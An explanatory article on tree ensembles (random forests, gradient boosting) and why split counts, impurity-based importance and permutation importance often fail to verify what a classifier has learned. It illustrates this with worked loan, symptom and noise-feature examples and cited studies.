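# Can feature importance and decision paths verify what a tree ensemble classifier has learned?

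## What is a tree ensemble, and what would it mean to verify what it has learned?

A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees to make one prediction. Each tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the input, such as whether an applicant's income is below 30,000. The two common kinds of ensemble are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both work on tabular data, in which each row is a case (a patient, a loan, a pump) and each column, or feature, holds one fact about that case.

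Much of the data in banks, hospitals and factories has this form. *TabTune* (2025), a paper on software for tabular models, describes boosted trees as the de facto standard for such data in both research and production. In engineering, *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026) uses three popular boosting libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, as baselines for modelling field irrigation. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformer-based models were the next most common, at 10%. Among firms that used AI, 72% explained their models with feature importance, which ranks the input features, and 64% with SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among them.

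Tree ensembles now have serious competition from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of tables, often synthetic, before they are applied to the user's own data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classification methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and two of these newer models had the best average results. However, no family of models was consistently best across the 3,030 datasets of *OmniTabBench* (2026), and in *Beyond IID* (2026) the foundation models that dominated 49 established datasets fell behind an ordinary neural network on 20 new ones. Baesens and colleagues still regard boosted trees as the standard solution for accurate credit scorecards, often with an explanation method applied afterwards.

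That explanation is often users' only reason to believe they know what the model has learned. Whether it is a good reason depends on how the model computes its output and on what "learned" means.

### How a decision tree grows

Training starts with all the examples in one group, the root node. The algorithm then looks for a test of the form "this feature is below this threshold" that divides the group into two groups whose classes are less mixed. To compare one test with another it needs a measure of mixture, which the field calls impurity. A common choice is the Gini index. If a fraction p<sub>k</sub> of the examples at a node belongs to class k, then

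G = Σ p<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>k</sub>) = 1 − Σ p<sub>k</sub>².

Gini impurity is the chance of mislabelling a random example from a node if you draw its label at random according to the node's class proportions. It is 0 when every example has the same class. With two classes, it peaks at 0.5 when the node is evenly divided.

Ten past loans, five repaid and five in default, have a Gini index of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. If a test on income puts four defaults and one repaid loan on one side, and one default and four repaid loans on the other, each side has an index of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The average, weighted by size, is also 0.32, so the test reduces impurity by 0.18. A test that splits off a single default leaves the other nine loans with an index of about 0.49, and the weighted decrease is under 0.06.

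The algorithm makes this calculation for every feature and every gap between neighbouring observed values, keeps the test with the largest decrease, and repeats the search inside each of the two new groups. It stops when a group contains only one class or the tree hits a limit the developer set on its depth or group size. The final groups are the leaves, and each stores its majority class or class proportions.

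The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available now without considering later splits. The training data also don't determine the exact threshold. If the nearest incomes on either side of the chosen split are 28,000 and 32,000, any threshold between them reduces impurity by the same amount, and most software uses the midpoint. Whether an applicant who earns 29,500 goes left or right therefore depends on the software's convention.

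### Forests and boosting

Single trees are unstable. Moving one example can change the split at the top, and with it everything below. A random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, deals with this by averaging. If each tree's output has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of N trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks only if the trees differ from one another, so the algorithm adds randomness in two places. It grows each tree on a fresh sample drawn with replacement from the training data, which on average leaves out about 37% of the examples, and at each node it considers only a random subset of the features (commonly the square root of the total number). The trees are grown independently, so their order doesn't matter.

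Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence. It starts with the same score for everyone, measures the prediction errors, and grows a small tree to predict them. It adds a scaled-down version of that tree's output to the score, then repeats the process with the new errors. For example, if the current score gives a loan a 0.3 probability of default and the borrower did default, the error is 0.7, and training pushes the next tree towards a positive correction for similar loans. These trees choose splits by how much they reduce prediction loss instead of by the Gini index, but they search over features and thresholds in the same way. A leaf in the two-hundredth tree holds a correction to the sum of the first 199, so it has little meaning alone.

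The difference between random forests and boosted trees matters much less after training. In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) use one definition for both. Each leaf has a class and a weight. The ensemble adds up the weights of the leaves that an input reaches, separately for each class, and predicts the class with the largest total. In a forest that decides by majority vote, every weight is 1, while in a boosted model the weights are fitted scores and can be negative. They also show that any majority-vote forest has an equivalent boosted model of manageable (polynomial) size, so a method for checking boosted trees can in principle check these forests too.

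### A function made of boxes

A path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a list of thresholds, each bounding one feature from above or below. Together they mark out a box in the input space, such as all applicants under 50 with incomes between 300 and 600. Every input in the box reaches the same leaf and gets the same output. A tree with L leaves thus divides the input space into L boxes that do not overlap and leave no gaps.

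With a second tree, each input lies in one box from each tree, and the output depends on the pair. The ensemble's own boxes are the overlaps between the trees' boxes. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a toy loan model of three boosted trees, whose inputs are income on a scale from 0 to 1,000, a numerical code for race, and age. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 gets 0.85 from the first tree, 0.70 from the second and 0.72 from the third. The sum is 2.27, which the logistic function turns into a confidence of about 0.91. Everyone with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code below 2 and an age below 50 gets the same confidence. The three trees have three, four and two leaves, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Zhao and colleagues state as a general lemma that the boxes cover the whole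 input space, no two overlap, and prediction and confidence are constant within each.

Ensembles are hard to survey because the number of possible leaf combinations multiplies with each added tree. T trees with L leaves each allow up to L<sup>T</sup> combinations, so a hundred trees of eight leaves allow about 10<sup>90</sup>. Many of these combinations can never occur, because they would require an input to satisfy contradictory tests. Izza and colleagues give the example of a small boosted model trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, which has six trees and 576 combinations of leaves. Its trees share only six thresholds: four on petal length, one on petal width and one on sepal width. These divide the input space into at most 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 cells, so at most 20 of the 576 combinations can occur.

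Larger ensembles divide the input space into too many regions for a person to inspect. In an illustration in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016), five trees generate more than a thousand regions. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, enumerated the non-empty regions of random forests on several small datasets. The count stayed far below the theoretical maximum but still passed a million after a handful of trees. An ensemble can be rewritten as a single tree, and *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) proves that this tree need be no deeper than the sum of the original trees' depths. For a hundred trees of depth five, that bound is 500, so it does not guarantee a tree that a person could read.

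Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also counted the boxes that contain any training, validation or test data. With ordinary trees, nearly every occupied box held a single example. A new applicant will therefore usually land in a box that contained no training cases. Neighbouring boxes share most of their leaves, so their outputs tend to be similar. But a test set of a thousand cases can reach at most a thousand of the millions of boxes, and it doesn't establish what the function does in the rest.

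### Four things "what it has learned" can mean

People who say that a classifier "has learned that income matters" may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Changing this feature alone changes the output for at least some inputs | A proof that it never does |
| Rule | The classifier obeys a stated rule on every input in a stated domain | One case that breaks the rule |
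| Accuracy | The classifier performs as well on new data as it did in development | Clearly worse results on fresh cases |
| World | The classifier's rule matches how things actually work | Evidence, usually from outside the training data, that they work differently |

The rule claim needs a precise statement, called a specification. An example is "For applicants aged 18 to 90 with incomes up to 500,000, a rise in income with all else equal never turns an approval into a refusal." "Income should matter in a sensible way" is too vague to be a specification.

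A bank might use boosted trees to predict default from income, debt, age and whether the application came through a branch, the website or a broker. Two applicants who differ only in income get different decisions, which is enough to prove the dependence claim. But the income rule is false, because the model approves a 23-year-old who earns 60,000 and refuses the same person at 62,000. A few 23-year-olds in the training data who earned about 62,000 happened to default, and several trees placed thresholds around them. Few applicants have that combination of age and income, so the model is as accurate on next month's applicants as it was in development, and the accuracy claim is still true.

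The world claim fails for another reason. One dishonest broker had been sending in forged payslips, so the trees learned that loans made through brokers tend to default. That pattern holds only while that broker stays in business. Applying through a broker doesn't itself affect whether anyone repays, and after the bank drops the dishonest broker, the model will keep marking down honest people who apply through the others.

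There are also other cases where one of these claims is true and another is false. A classifier that refuses every applicant obeys the income rule but depends on no feature. Another might obey the rule for every applicant but lose accuracy in a recession, when defaults rise at all incomes.

### Verification and plausibility

To verify a claim is to run a check that would have failed if the claim were false. Suppose the bank's analysts produce a chart of feature importance with income at the top, followed by debt. The chart doesn't test the income rule, because a model without the odd refusal at 62,000 would have produced almost the same chart. It seems plausible largely because it agrees with what every loan officer already believed. A chart with the application channel at the top would have been more useful, since somebody might have asked why. Izza and colleagues make the broader complaint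 that most explanation methods in common use carry no formal guarantee about the model they explain.

Checks also vary in strength. Suppose the bank requires 90% accuracy on new applicants and the model's true accuracy is 85%. The model has about a 40% chance of passing a trial of 20 applicants, where it needs to get at least 18 right. Its chance of passing a trial of 1,000 is below one in ten thousand. Both trials test the accuracy claim, but only the larger one comes close to verifying it, and only for applicants who resemble those in the trial.

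The rule claim can be checked exactly because there are finitely many boxes and the output is constant on each. In principle, a program could go through them all, comparing boxes where the rule concerns pairs of applicants, until it had either a proof that the rule holds or a counterexample, such as the 23-year-old on 60,000 and on 62,000. Zhao and colleagues describe verification as this search for a formal proof or a counterexample, which is usually called formal verification. Checking every box is infeasible for a model of ordinary size, so practical tools rely on solvers, programs that can rule out large regions at once. But no solver could have exposed the dishonest broker, because the thresholds and leaf values record only that broker loans went bad, and the reason was in the payslips.

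## What do split counts and impurity-based importance measure?

Most feature importance charts are calculated from the trees themselves, without any experiment on the finished model. During training, the algorithm chooses a feature for each node and calculates how much the split helps. Split count is the number of times a feature was chosen, and impurity-based importance adds up how much its splits helped.

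The split count of feature j is the number of nodes that test it, over all trees:

C<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>trees</sub> (number of nodes that test j).

A test at the root, which every applicant reaches, adds one to the count, the same as a test deep in the tree that only three training examples reached.

Impurity-based importance takes account of how many examples a split affects and how well it separates them. Suppose a node n holds N<sub>n</sub> of the N training examples and sends N<sub>L</sub> of them left and N<sub>R</sub> right. Its split reduces impurity by

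Δ(n) = G(n) − (N<sub>L</sub>/N<sub>n</sub>) G(L) − (N<sub>R</sub>/N<sub>n</sub>) G(R),

and the score of feature j in one tree is the weighted sum over the nodes that test it:

I<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>n tests j</sub> (N<sub>n</sub>/N) Δ(n).

A random forest averages this score over its trees. Boosted trees use the reduction in prediction loss instead of the reduction in impurity, and the score is usually called gain.

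In the earlier example of ten loans, a test on income reduced the Gini index from 0.5 to 0.32, so income's score is 0.18. Suppose that tests on debt then perfectly separate defaults from repaid loans in both new groups. Each group has an index of 0.32 and holds half the loans, so each test adds 0.16 to debt's score, for a total of 0.32. The two features' scores add up to 0.5, the impurity at the root. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) shows that, in general, the scores of all the features plus any impurity left in the leaves equal the impurity at the root. Impurity-based importance therefore divides a fixed total. In this tree, debt gets the larger share even though income gave the best first split.

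### Which score the software reports

The forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, report impurity-based importance, scaled so that the scores sum to 1. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no change to this. They record a fix to two gradient boosting classes that had scaled impurity values incorrectly, which in some cases produced unexpected trees.

XGBoost has two interfaces with different default importance measures. The function `get_score` returns the split count, called "weight", by default, according to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*. The scikit-learn-style interface defaults to "gain", according to MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*. In XGBoost, "gain" is the average gain per split, and the sum is called "total_gain". LightGBM defaults to the split count, and its "gain" option is a sum.

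Two analysts can therefore call different functions on the same XGBoost model and get two different rankings, both labeled "feature importance". Neither has made a mistake, but readers need to know which quantity each ranking is based on.

### The best case for the impurity score

The impurity score has a clear meaning when every feature acts on its own. Scornet studies regression, where the outcome is a number and the measure of impurity is its variance. Suppose the outcome is a sum of separate effects plus random noise,

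Y = m<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) + … + m<sub>d</sub>(X<sub>d</sub>) + noise,

and the features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Scornet proves that with enough data, and trees that are deep but not fully grown, the score of feature j comes as close as one likes to the variance of m<sub>j</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>). That is exactly the part of the outcome's variation that the feature explains. All trees agree on it in the limit, whichever feature they happen to split first.

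If each feature's effect is linear with slope α<sub>j</sub>, its score approaches α<sub>j</sub>²/12. Slopes of 6 and 2 give scores of 3 and about 0.33. The feature with three times the effect gets nine times the score, so even here the bar lengths in a chart are not proportional to the effects.

These conditions exclude most tree ensemble classifiers. Scornet notes that the result doesn't extend easily to classification, because the additive model has no equivalent there. The result also requires trees that stop early. In a fully grown tree, the scores add up to the explained variance plus the variance of the noise, so some features get credit for fitting noise, and Scornet warns against using the scores from such trees. By default, scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* grows full trees, with no depth limit and leaves as small as one example.

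A theorem that Gilles Louppe and colleagues proved in 2013 does cover classification, and it allows features to interact. It uses mutual information, written I(Y; X | B), which is the number of bits that feature X adds to one's knowledge of the outcome Y when one already knows the features in the set B. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, restate the result. With p features, it comes to

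Imp(X<sub>j</sub>) = (1/p) Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>p−1</sup> [mean of I(Y; X<sub>j</sub> | B) over all sets B of k other features].

The score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome no matter what else is known. Suppose a pump fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, and all four combinations of valve positions are equally common. The position of either valve alone provides no information about failure. Once the other valve's position is known, it determines whether the pump fails, which provides one bit of information. Each valve therefore scores half a bit, the average of 0 and 1, even though its effect is purely an interaction with the other valve.

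The theorem assumes an idealised forest with infinitely many trees and unlimited data. All features are categorical, and each split makes one branch for every value of the feature. The feature for each split is chosen at random, without comparing impurities, and each tree grows until it has used every feature.

The random choice of features is easy to overlook among these conditions, but it makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose one feature completely determines a yes-or-no outcome, with both outcomes equally common, and a second feature copies the first with errors in 5% of cases. In the idealised forest, the original scores about 0.64 bits and the copy about 0.36. An ordinary algorithm that compares the two at every root always splits on the original, which leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. The copy therefore scores zero, although it would predict the outcome correctly 95%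 of the time on its own. With limited data, useless features can also receive positive scores.

Both theorems are about how features relate to the outcome in the population the data came from, not about the rule inside a particular trained model.

### Fever and Cough

The importance scores can fail to rank features by how much the model relies on them. Lundberg and Lee gave a small counterexample in 2017, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) developed it. The counterexample uses two models, each a single tree that predicts a score from two symptoms.

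Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Its tree tests fever first, then cough. Model B outputs 90 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for one with only a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Its tree tests cough first, then fever. In each tree, every leaf holds a quarter of the patients, and the training labels match the outputs exactly.

Model B relies more on Cough than Model A does. In Model A, adding a cough raises the output by 80 if the patient has a fever and doesn't change it otherwise. In Model B, adding a cough raises the output by 90 with a fever and by 10 without. Fever has the same effect in both models, raising the output by 80 if the patient has a cough and not changing it otherwise.

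A test's gain is the variance it removes, weighted by the share of the data it splits. Model A's mean output is 20. The root test on Fever splits the data into halves with mean outputs of 0 and 40, each 20 away from the overall mean, so its gain is 20² = 400. The test on Cough then splits the patients with fever into groups with outputs of 0 and 80, each 40 away from their mean. This removes a variance of 40² = 1,600 in half the data, so its gain is 800.

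Model B's mean output is 25. The root test on Cough splits the patients into halves with mean outputs of 0 and 50, each 25 from the overall mean, so Cough's gain is 25² = 625. Among patients with a cough, the outputs are 10 and 90, each 40 from their mean. The Fever test applies only to this half of the patients, so its gain is 40²/2 = 800.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at the root | Fever | Cough |
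| Gain of Fever | 400 | 800 |
| Gain of Cough | 800 | 625 |
| Splits on Fever | 1 | 2 |
| Splits on Cough | 2 | 1 |

Cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 although the model relies on it more, and Fever's gain doubles although its effect hasn't changed, so gain wrongly ranks Fever above Cough. Split counts shift in the same wrong direction, partly because each tree contains a split that does almost nothing. Model A, for example, tests Cough among patients without fever, where both leaves hold 0 after rounding. Lundberg and colleagues explain that tiny differences between the leaves kept the algorithm from pruning these splits. Each one still adds as much to the count as a split that moves the output by 80.

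Lundberg and colleagues call a feature's importance score inconsistent if it can fall when a model changes to rely more on that feature. They conclude that neither gain nor split count reliably measures a feature's overall importance. The path contributions that some tools compute for single predictions are also inconsistent.

When two features act jointly, the one the tree tests later gets most of the gain from their joint effect. Making Cough more important in Model B moved it to the root, which lowered its gain from 800 to 625. A tree that tests Fever first can produce the same outputs as Model B, and in that tree Fever gains 400 and Cough 1,025. If both models had the same feature at the root, Cough's gain would rise as it should, from 800 to 1,025 with Fever at the root or from 400 to 625 with Cough at the root.

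Scornet finds the same thing in a model with continuous features, where the outcome is 4X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> plus noise. One tree can split first on X<sub>1</sub> and another on X<sub>2</sub>, but after two levels both have divided the square of possible inputs into the same four quarters. At that point, the feature each tree split on first has an importance of 0.25, and the other has 0.3125. For some pairs of trees, this gap persists at any depth. Two trees that make identical predictions can therefore give different importance scores, so the scores depend on more than the prediction function.

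Averaging over many trees helps if they differ enough in their order of tests. Suppose half the trees in a forest tested Fever first and half tested Cough first. Fever's average gain would be 600 for both sets of outputs, and Cough's would rise from 600 to 825, which is the right pattern. Scornet likewise recommends averaging over many shallow trees. But the mix may not be even. A greedy algorithm that compares both features will always put Cough at the root of Model B, since Cough's gain there is 625 and Fever's is 400. Random forests sometimes exclude the stronger feature from the candidates at a node, so the weaker one can be chosen. Many boosted models consider all the features at every node, so the feature with the larger first gain is tested first. SHAP values are based on averaging over every order.

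XGBoost's average gain per split happens to work on these trees, with Cough rising from 400 to 625 and Fever staying at 400. This is because the two nearly empty splits halve the average gain of whichever feature the tree tests second. Pruning those splits would make Cough fall again, from 800 to 625.

### What a single number leaves out

Very different rules can produce the same score, even when the score is stable and correctly computed. Suppose the applicants at two lenders are spread evenly in age from 20 to 80. One lender's model predicts default for everyone under 30 and the other's for everyone over 70, and each fits its own training data perfectly with one split. In both models, age has a split count of 1 and an impurity score of 2 × (1/6) × (5/6), or about 0.28. Neither score shows whether a model predicts default for the youngest applicants or the oldest.

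If a clerk swapped the codes for "repaid" and "default" throughout the training data, the model would reverse every prediction, but its feature importance chart would not change. The Gini index treats the classes alike, so the algorithm would find the same splits with the same decreases in impurity.

Gains also don't show whether features interact. Model A gives Fever a gain of 400 and Cough 800. An additive model, which has no interactions, has the same gains if it adds 40 points for a fever and about 57 for a cough. But a patient with only a fever gets 0 from Model A and 40 from the additive model. A doctor therefore could not tell from the gains whether the model requires both symptoms before raising an alarm.

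A single score also averages over regions where a feature matters a great deal and regions where it doesn't matter. Sutera and colleagues construct a case with three yes-or-no variables. When the second and third agree, which happens in half of all cases, the outcome equals the first. When they disagree, the outcome is one of two other values, chosen at random, so the first variable provides no information about it. Over all cases, the first variable provides half a bit of information about the outcome.

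Calculating the information separately for each value of the third variable doesn't reveal this, because the result is half a bit both times. The difference appears only when the second and third variables are fixed together, which gives 1 bit in some cases and 0 in others. Sutera and colleagues propose a modified score that compares, at each node, the information a feature carries overall with the information it carries in a chosen context. Under the same idealised conditions, this score is zero for every value of the context exactly when the context never changes what the feature contributes. The score can flag a feature whose role varies, but an analyst has to choose the context first.

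The income rule turns on exactly what the score discards: the direction of the effect, the thresholds and the applicant's other features.

### When the count is zero

Zero is the only split count that proves anything about whether the model depends directly on a feature. If no node in any tree tests the feature, two inputs that differ only in that feature reach the same leaf in every tree, so the ensemble makes the same prediction for both. This holds for every possible input, including those unlike anything in the training data. A zero split count therefore proves that the model does not depend directly on the feature, and checking it doesn't require a solver.

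The proof requires a count of exactly zero in the model that the organisation uses. A bar that looks empty on a chart may represent a small positive number. An impurity score of zero is not enough either, as the pump with two valves shows. Whichever valve a tree tests first, half the cases on each side are failures, just as before the split, so the test does not reduce impurity. The test on the other valve then separates the cases perfectly and accounts for the whole 0.5 reduction in impurity. The first valve's impurity score is therefore exactly zero, although changing its position always reverses the prediction. By default, scikit-learn's forests do not require a minimum decrease in impurity, so their trees can contain such splits.

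A zero split count also means only that the trees never test that column directly. If the bank's software divides debt by income before the data reach the model, the trees may test that ratio and never test income itself. Income then has a split count of zero, but a pay rise can still change the decision.

Other features can also stand in for the missing one. Suppose the bank removes the application channel from its data because of the dishonest broker, but keeps a column for commission paid. Only brokers receive commission, so a test for commission above zero identifies broker loans perfectly. The channel no longer has a direct effect, but honest applicants who come through a broker get the same low scores as before. The same problem arises when a lender deletes a legally protected characteristic, such as race, and keeps the postcode. Race then has a split count of zero because the lender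 doesn't feed it into the trees, but people of different races with otherwise similar finances may still get different decisions.

A positive split count does not prove that a feature affects the output. Suppose one tree in a boosted model adds 1 when income is above 30,000 and subtracts 1 otherwise, and another does the reverse. Income has two splits, but the two trees cancel out for every applicant.

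Exact cancellation of that kind is rare, but in forests that decide by majority vote, more ordinary splits can also add to a feature's importance without affecting any decision. For example, a node might hold 100 past loans, 75 of them repaid. A test on income sends 50 loans each way, with 45 repaid on one side and 30 on the other. This reduces the Gini index from 0.375 to 0.33, which raises income's impurity-based importance. Both leaves still predict "repaid", so the split never changes the tree's vote. If every split on income were like this one, income would have a positive split count and impurity score but no influence on any decision.

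An analyst can often prove that a feature affects the output by changing its value in a few real cases and rerunning the model. If no prediction changes, the feature may still affect the output in regions of the input space that those cases missed.

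## Why can a useless feature receive a high score?

Suppose the bank adds a column of random numbers to its loan data. The column can still receive a high score. It has many distinct values, so the algorithm can try many thresholds on it, and one of them may separate the classes by luck. The algorithm also scores each split on the same examples it used to choose that split, so a lucky split scores as high as one that reflects a real pattern.

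### More thresholds, more lucky splits

Suppose a node has four loans, two repaid and two in default, and two columns unrelated to repayment. The first column holds a random yes or no, and two loans have each value. It allows only one split, which separates the classes perfectly a third of the time and otherwise doesn't reduce Gini impurity, so the average reduction is 0.17. The second column holds a different random number for each loan, which allows three thresholds, and the algorithm keeps the best. This column also separates the classes perfectly a third of the time, but when it doesn't, the algorithm can still split off the loan at one end of the range and reduce impurity by 0.17. Its average reduction is therefore 0.28.

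The advantage grows with the number of values. A numerical feature with a different value for each of n examples allows n − 1 thresholds. If categories have no natural order, some software considers every way of dividing them into two groups. For k categories there are 2<sup>k−1</sup> − 1 ways, which is one for two categories, seven for four and more than half a million for twenty.

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) measured the effect in a simulation with 120 examples and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, the class labels were set by coin toss, so all five features were useless and should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, random forests split more often on the features with more categories, and the bias in impurity-based importance was even stronger.

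In the second experiment, only the two-category feature was informative. One class had a probability of 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other, a strong effect. Yet the feature's average impurity score was only slightly higher than when it was useless, and the scores did not identify it as the informative feature. The bias also made the predictions worse. The forests misclassified about 40% of new cases, while the best possible rule using the informative feature would have misclassified 30%. Forests that sampled without replacement and chose features with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories misclassified 34%.

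Sampling with replacement adds to the problem because the repeated examples exaggerate any accidental association in the data. Strobl and colleagues found that this effect is also larger for features with more categories.

Li and Melikechi (2026) prove in *Just add noise* that if no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature instead of a categorical one approaches 1 as the dataset grows. In trees of limited depth with large enough nodes, the continuous features end up with all the importance.

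They also analyse a case where both features matter. The outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The two features should have equal scores, but in fully grown trees the continuous one gets two thirds of the importance and the other gets one third. Once a tree has split on the two-valued feature, that feature is constant in each branch and can't be used again. The later splits that fit the noise can only use the continuous feature, which raises its score.

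### Credit for fitting noise

A split cannot increase the weighted impurity of the examples used to grow the tree. Each split therefore raises its feature's score or leaves it unchanged, even when the split worsens predictions on new cases.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, work out how much credit noise features can collect. A noise feature is one that is independent of the outcome. For trees with at most d levels and at least m examples in each leaf, trained on n examples with p features, they prove that

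expected total score of all noise features ≤ C · d · log(np)/m,

where C is a constant. The bound holds even for the worst tree of that depth and leaf size. It assumes that the noise features are independent of one another and of the useful features. Because the theorem doesn't give a value for C, nobody can use it to calculate how much of a particular bar in a chart is noise. But it does show which settings matter: deep trees with small leaves, such as those in scikit-learn's default forests, are the most exposed.

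In the extreme case where every feature is noise, the scores of a fully grown tree still add up to the full variance of the labels, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose the bank replaced its loan outcomes with coin tosses, half heads and half tails. As long as no two applicants had identical records, a fully grown tree could separate all the heads from the tails, and its scores would add up to 0.5, the same total as for real outcomes of which half are defaults. Since scikit-learn rescales the scores to sum to 1, a reader can't tell from the total length of the bars whether the model has found a real pattern.

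Deeper trees can cause impurity-based importance to rank useless features above an informative one. In *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, Zhou and Hooker (2020) simulated 1,000 examples with ten features. Only one feature, which had two values, was informative, and its effect was weak, moving the probability of one class from 0.45 to 0.55. In forests with trees of depth 3, this feature ranked about fourth on average. At depth 10, it ranked last in all 100 repetitions.

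The same thing happens with real data. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, the developers added a column of random numbers and a column with three random categories to Titanic passenger records, then trained a forest to predict who survived. Its accuracy was 1.000 on the training passengers and 0.814 on the test passengers. Impurity-based importance ranked the random numbers among the most important features, well above the random categories. Zhou and Hooker also added random numbers to census records and trained a forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The random column ranked third out of fourteen.

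A classifier can have a badly misleading importance chart even when it does reasonably well on test data, as this one did with an accuracy of 0.814 on new passengers. When the scikit-learn developers limited the trees by requiring at least 20 examples in each leaf, the random columns became less important. Training accuracy fell to 0.810, and test accuracy rose to 0.832.

### Scoring splits on other examples

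One remedy is to score each split on examples that the tree did not train on. In a random forest, these can be the examples left out of that tree's random sample, known as out-of-bag examples.

Simply recalculating the decrease in impurity on these examples doesn't work. Suppose the test that divided ten loans into a group with 80% defaults and a group with 20% had used a random number instead of income. Among out-of-bag loans, the first group might have 40% defaults and the second 60%. The tree still predicts default for the first group and repayment for the second, so it is wrong about 60% of the loans in each. But the two groups still differ, so the recalculated Gini index falls from 0.5 to 0.48, and the random number gets credit for a split that made predictions worse.

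Zhou and Hooker instead combine the class proportions from the two sets of examples. If a fraction p<sub>k</sub> of the training examples at a node belongs to class k, and p′<sub>k</sub> of the held-out examples, their impurity is

H′ = 1 − Σ p<sub>k</sub>p′<sub>k</sub>.

If half of the held-out loans on each side are defaults, H′ is 0.5 before and after the split, so the split adds nothing to the random number's importance. In the case where the held-out groups lean the opposite way from the training groups, H′ rises from 0.5 to 0.56. That split contributes −0.06, so lucky and unlucky splits can cancel out.

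Li and colleagues derive a similar correction in a different way. A feature's path contribution is the change in a tree's expected output at the steps on an example's path that test the feature. They prove that impurity-based importance equals the average, over the training examples, of the path contribution multiplied by the label. The importance score therefore uses the training labels twice, to set the tree's outputs and to evaluate them. Their corrected score uses out-of-bag examples for the evaluation.

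They compared the methods on simulated data with 50 features, of which five were relevant, and on real genomic features with simulated labels. The table gives the results for classification with fully grown trees. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature outranks a randomly chosen noise feature, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Simulated features | Genomic features |
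|---|---|---|
| Impurity-based importance | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag examples | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues' correction | 0.76 | 0.87 |

On the simulated features, the ordinary score was much worse than guessing, because the relevant features had few distinct values and most of the noise features had many. Permutation importance did poorly on both datasets. Li and colleagues attribute this to a signal so weak that the forests were already inaccurate, and shuffling a feature could lower their accuracy only slightly.

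Zhou and Hooker also prove that their score averages zero for a feature independent of the outcome in every box of the input space. A column of random numbers meets that condition, but a useless feature correlated with a useful one usually doesn't, because it predicts the outcome when used alone.

Other corrections compare features with ones that are known to be useless. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, provide a fast version for forests, available in the R package ranger. Li and Melikechi propose a simpler correction that adds a tiny random number to every categorical value before training. The categories remain distinct, but each categorical feature now has as many possible thresholds as a continuous one. In their example with two equally important features, both scores become one half. The trees still fit the noise, but now equally through both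 features.

They tested this on real data by adding a shuffled copy of every feature, which is useless by construction. On a dataset of 1,000 German loans with 20 features, they ran a selection procedure designed to keep false discoveries to 10%. With ordinary random forest scores, it selected 6.7 of the 20 shuffled copies on average. After they added noise to the categorical features, it selected none of them. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) cites evidence that SHAP values averaged over a dataset can also favour features with many values, so they need checking too.

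### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ignores the splits and tests the finished model. For income, the procedure is:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out loans.
2. Shuffle the income column, so that each applicant gets another applicant's income and keeps their own values for everything else.
3. Run the same model, without retraining, and measure its accuracy again.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. Repeat with new shuffles and average the differences.

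If shuffling the income values lowers accuracy from 85% to 78%, income has a permutation importance of 0.07. Breiman's original version for random forests measures this drop for each tree on its out-of-bag examples, then averages over the trees.

The scikit-learn developers measured permutation importance on the Titanic data. On the test passengers, sex and ticket class ranked highest and both random columns scored close to zero. On the training passengers, the random columns ranked much higher, because the forest had used them only to memorise those passengers.

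Useless features score about zero on average, but a single score can be far from zero. In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, permutation scores varied most for the useless feature with 20 categories. When the informative feature was weak (probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55), it got the highest of the five scores in only 19% of runs, about what picking a feature at random would give. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, it got the highest score in 93% of runs.

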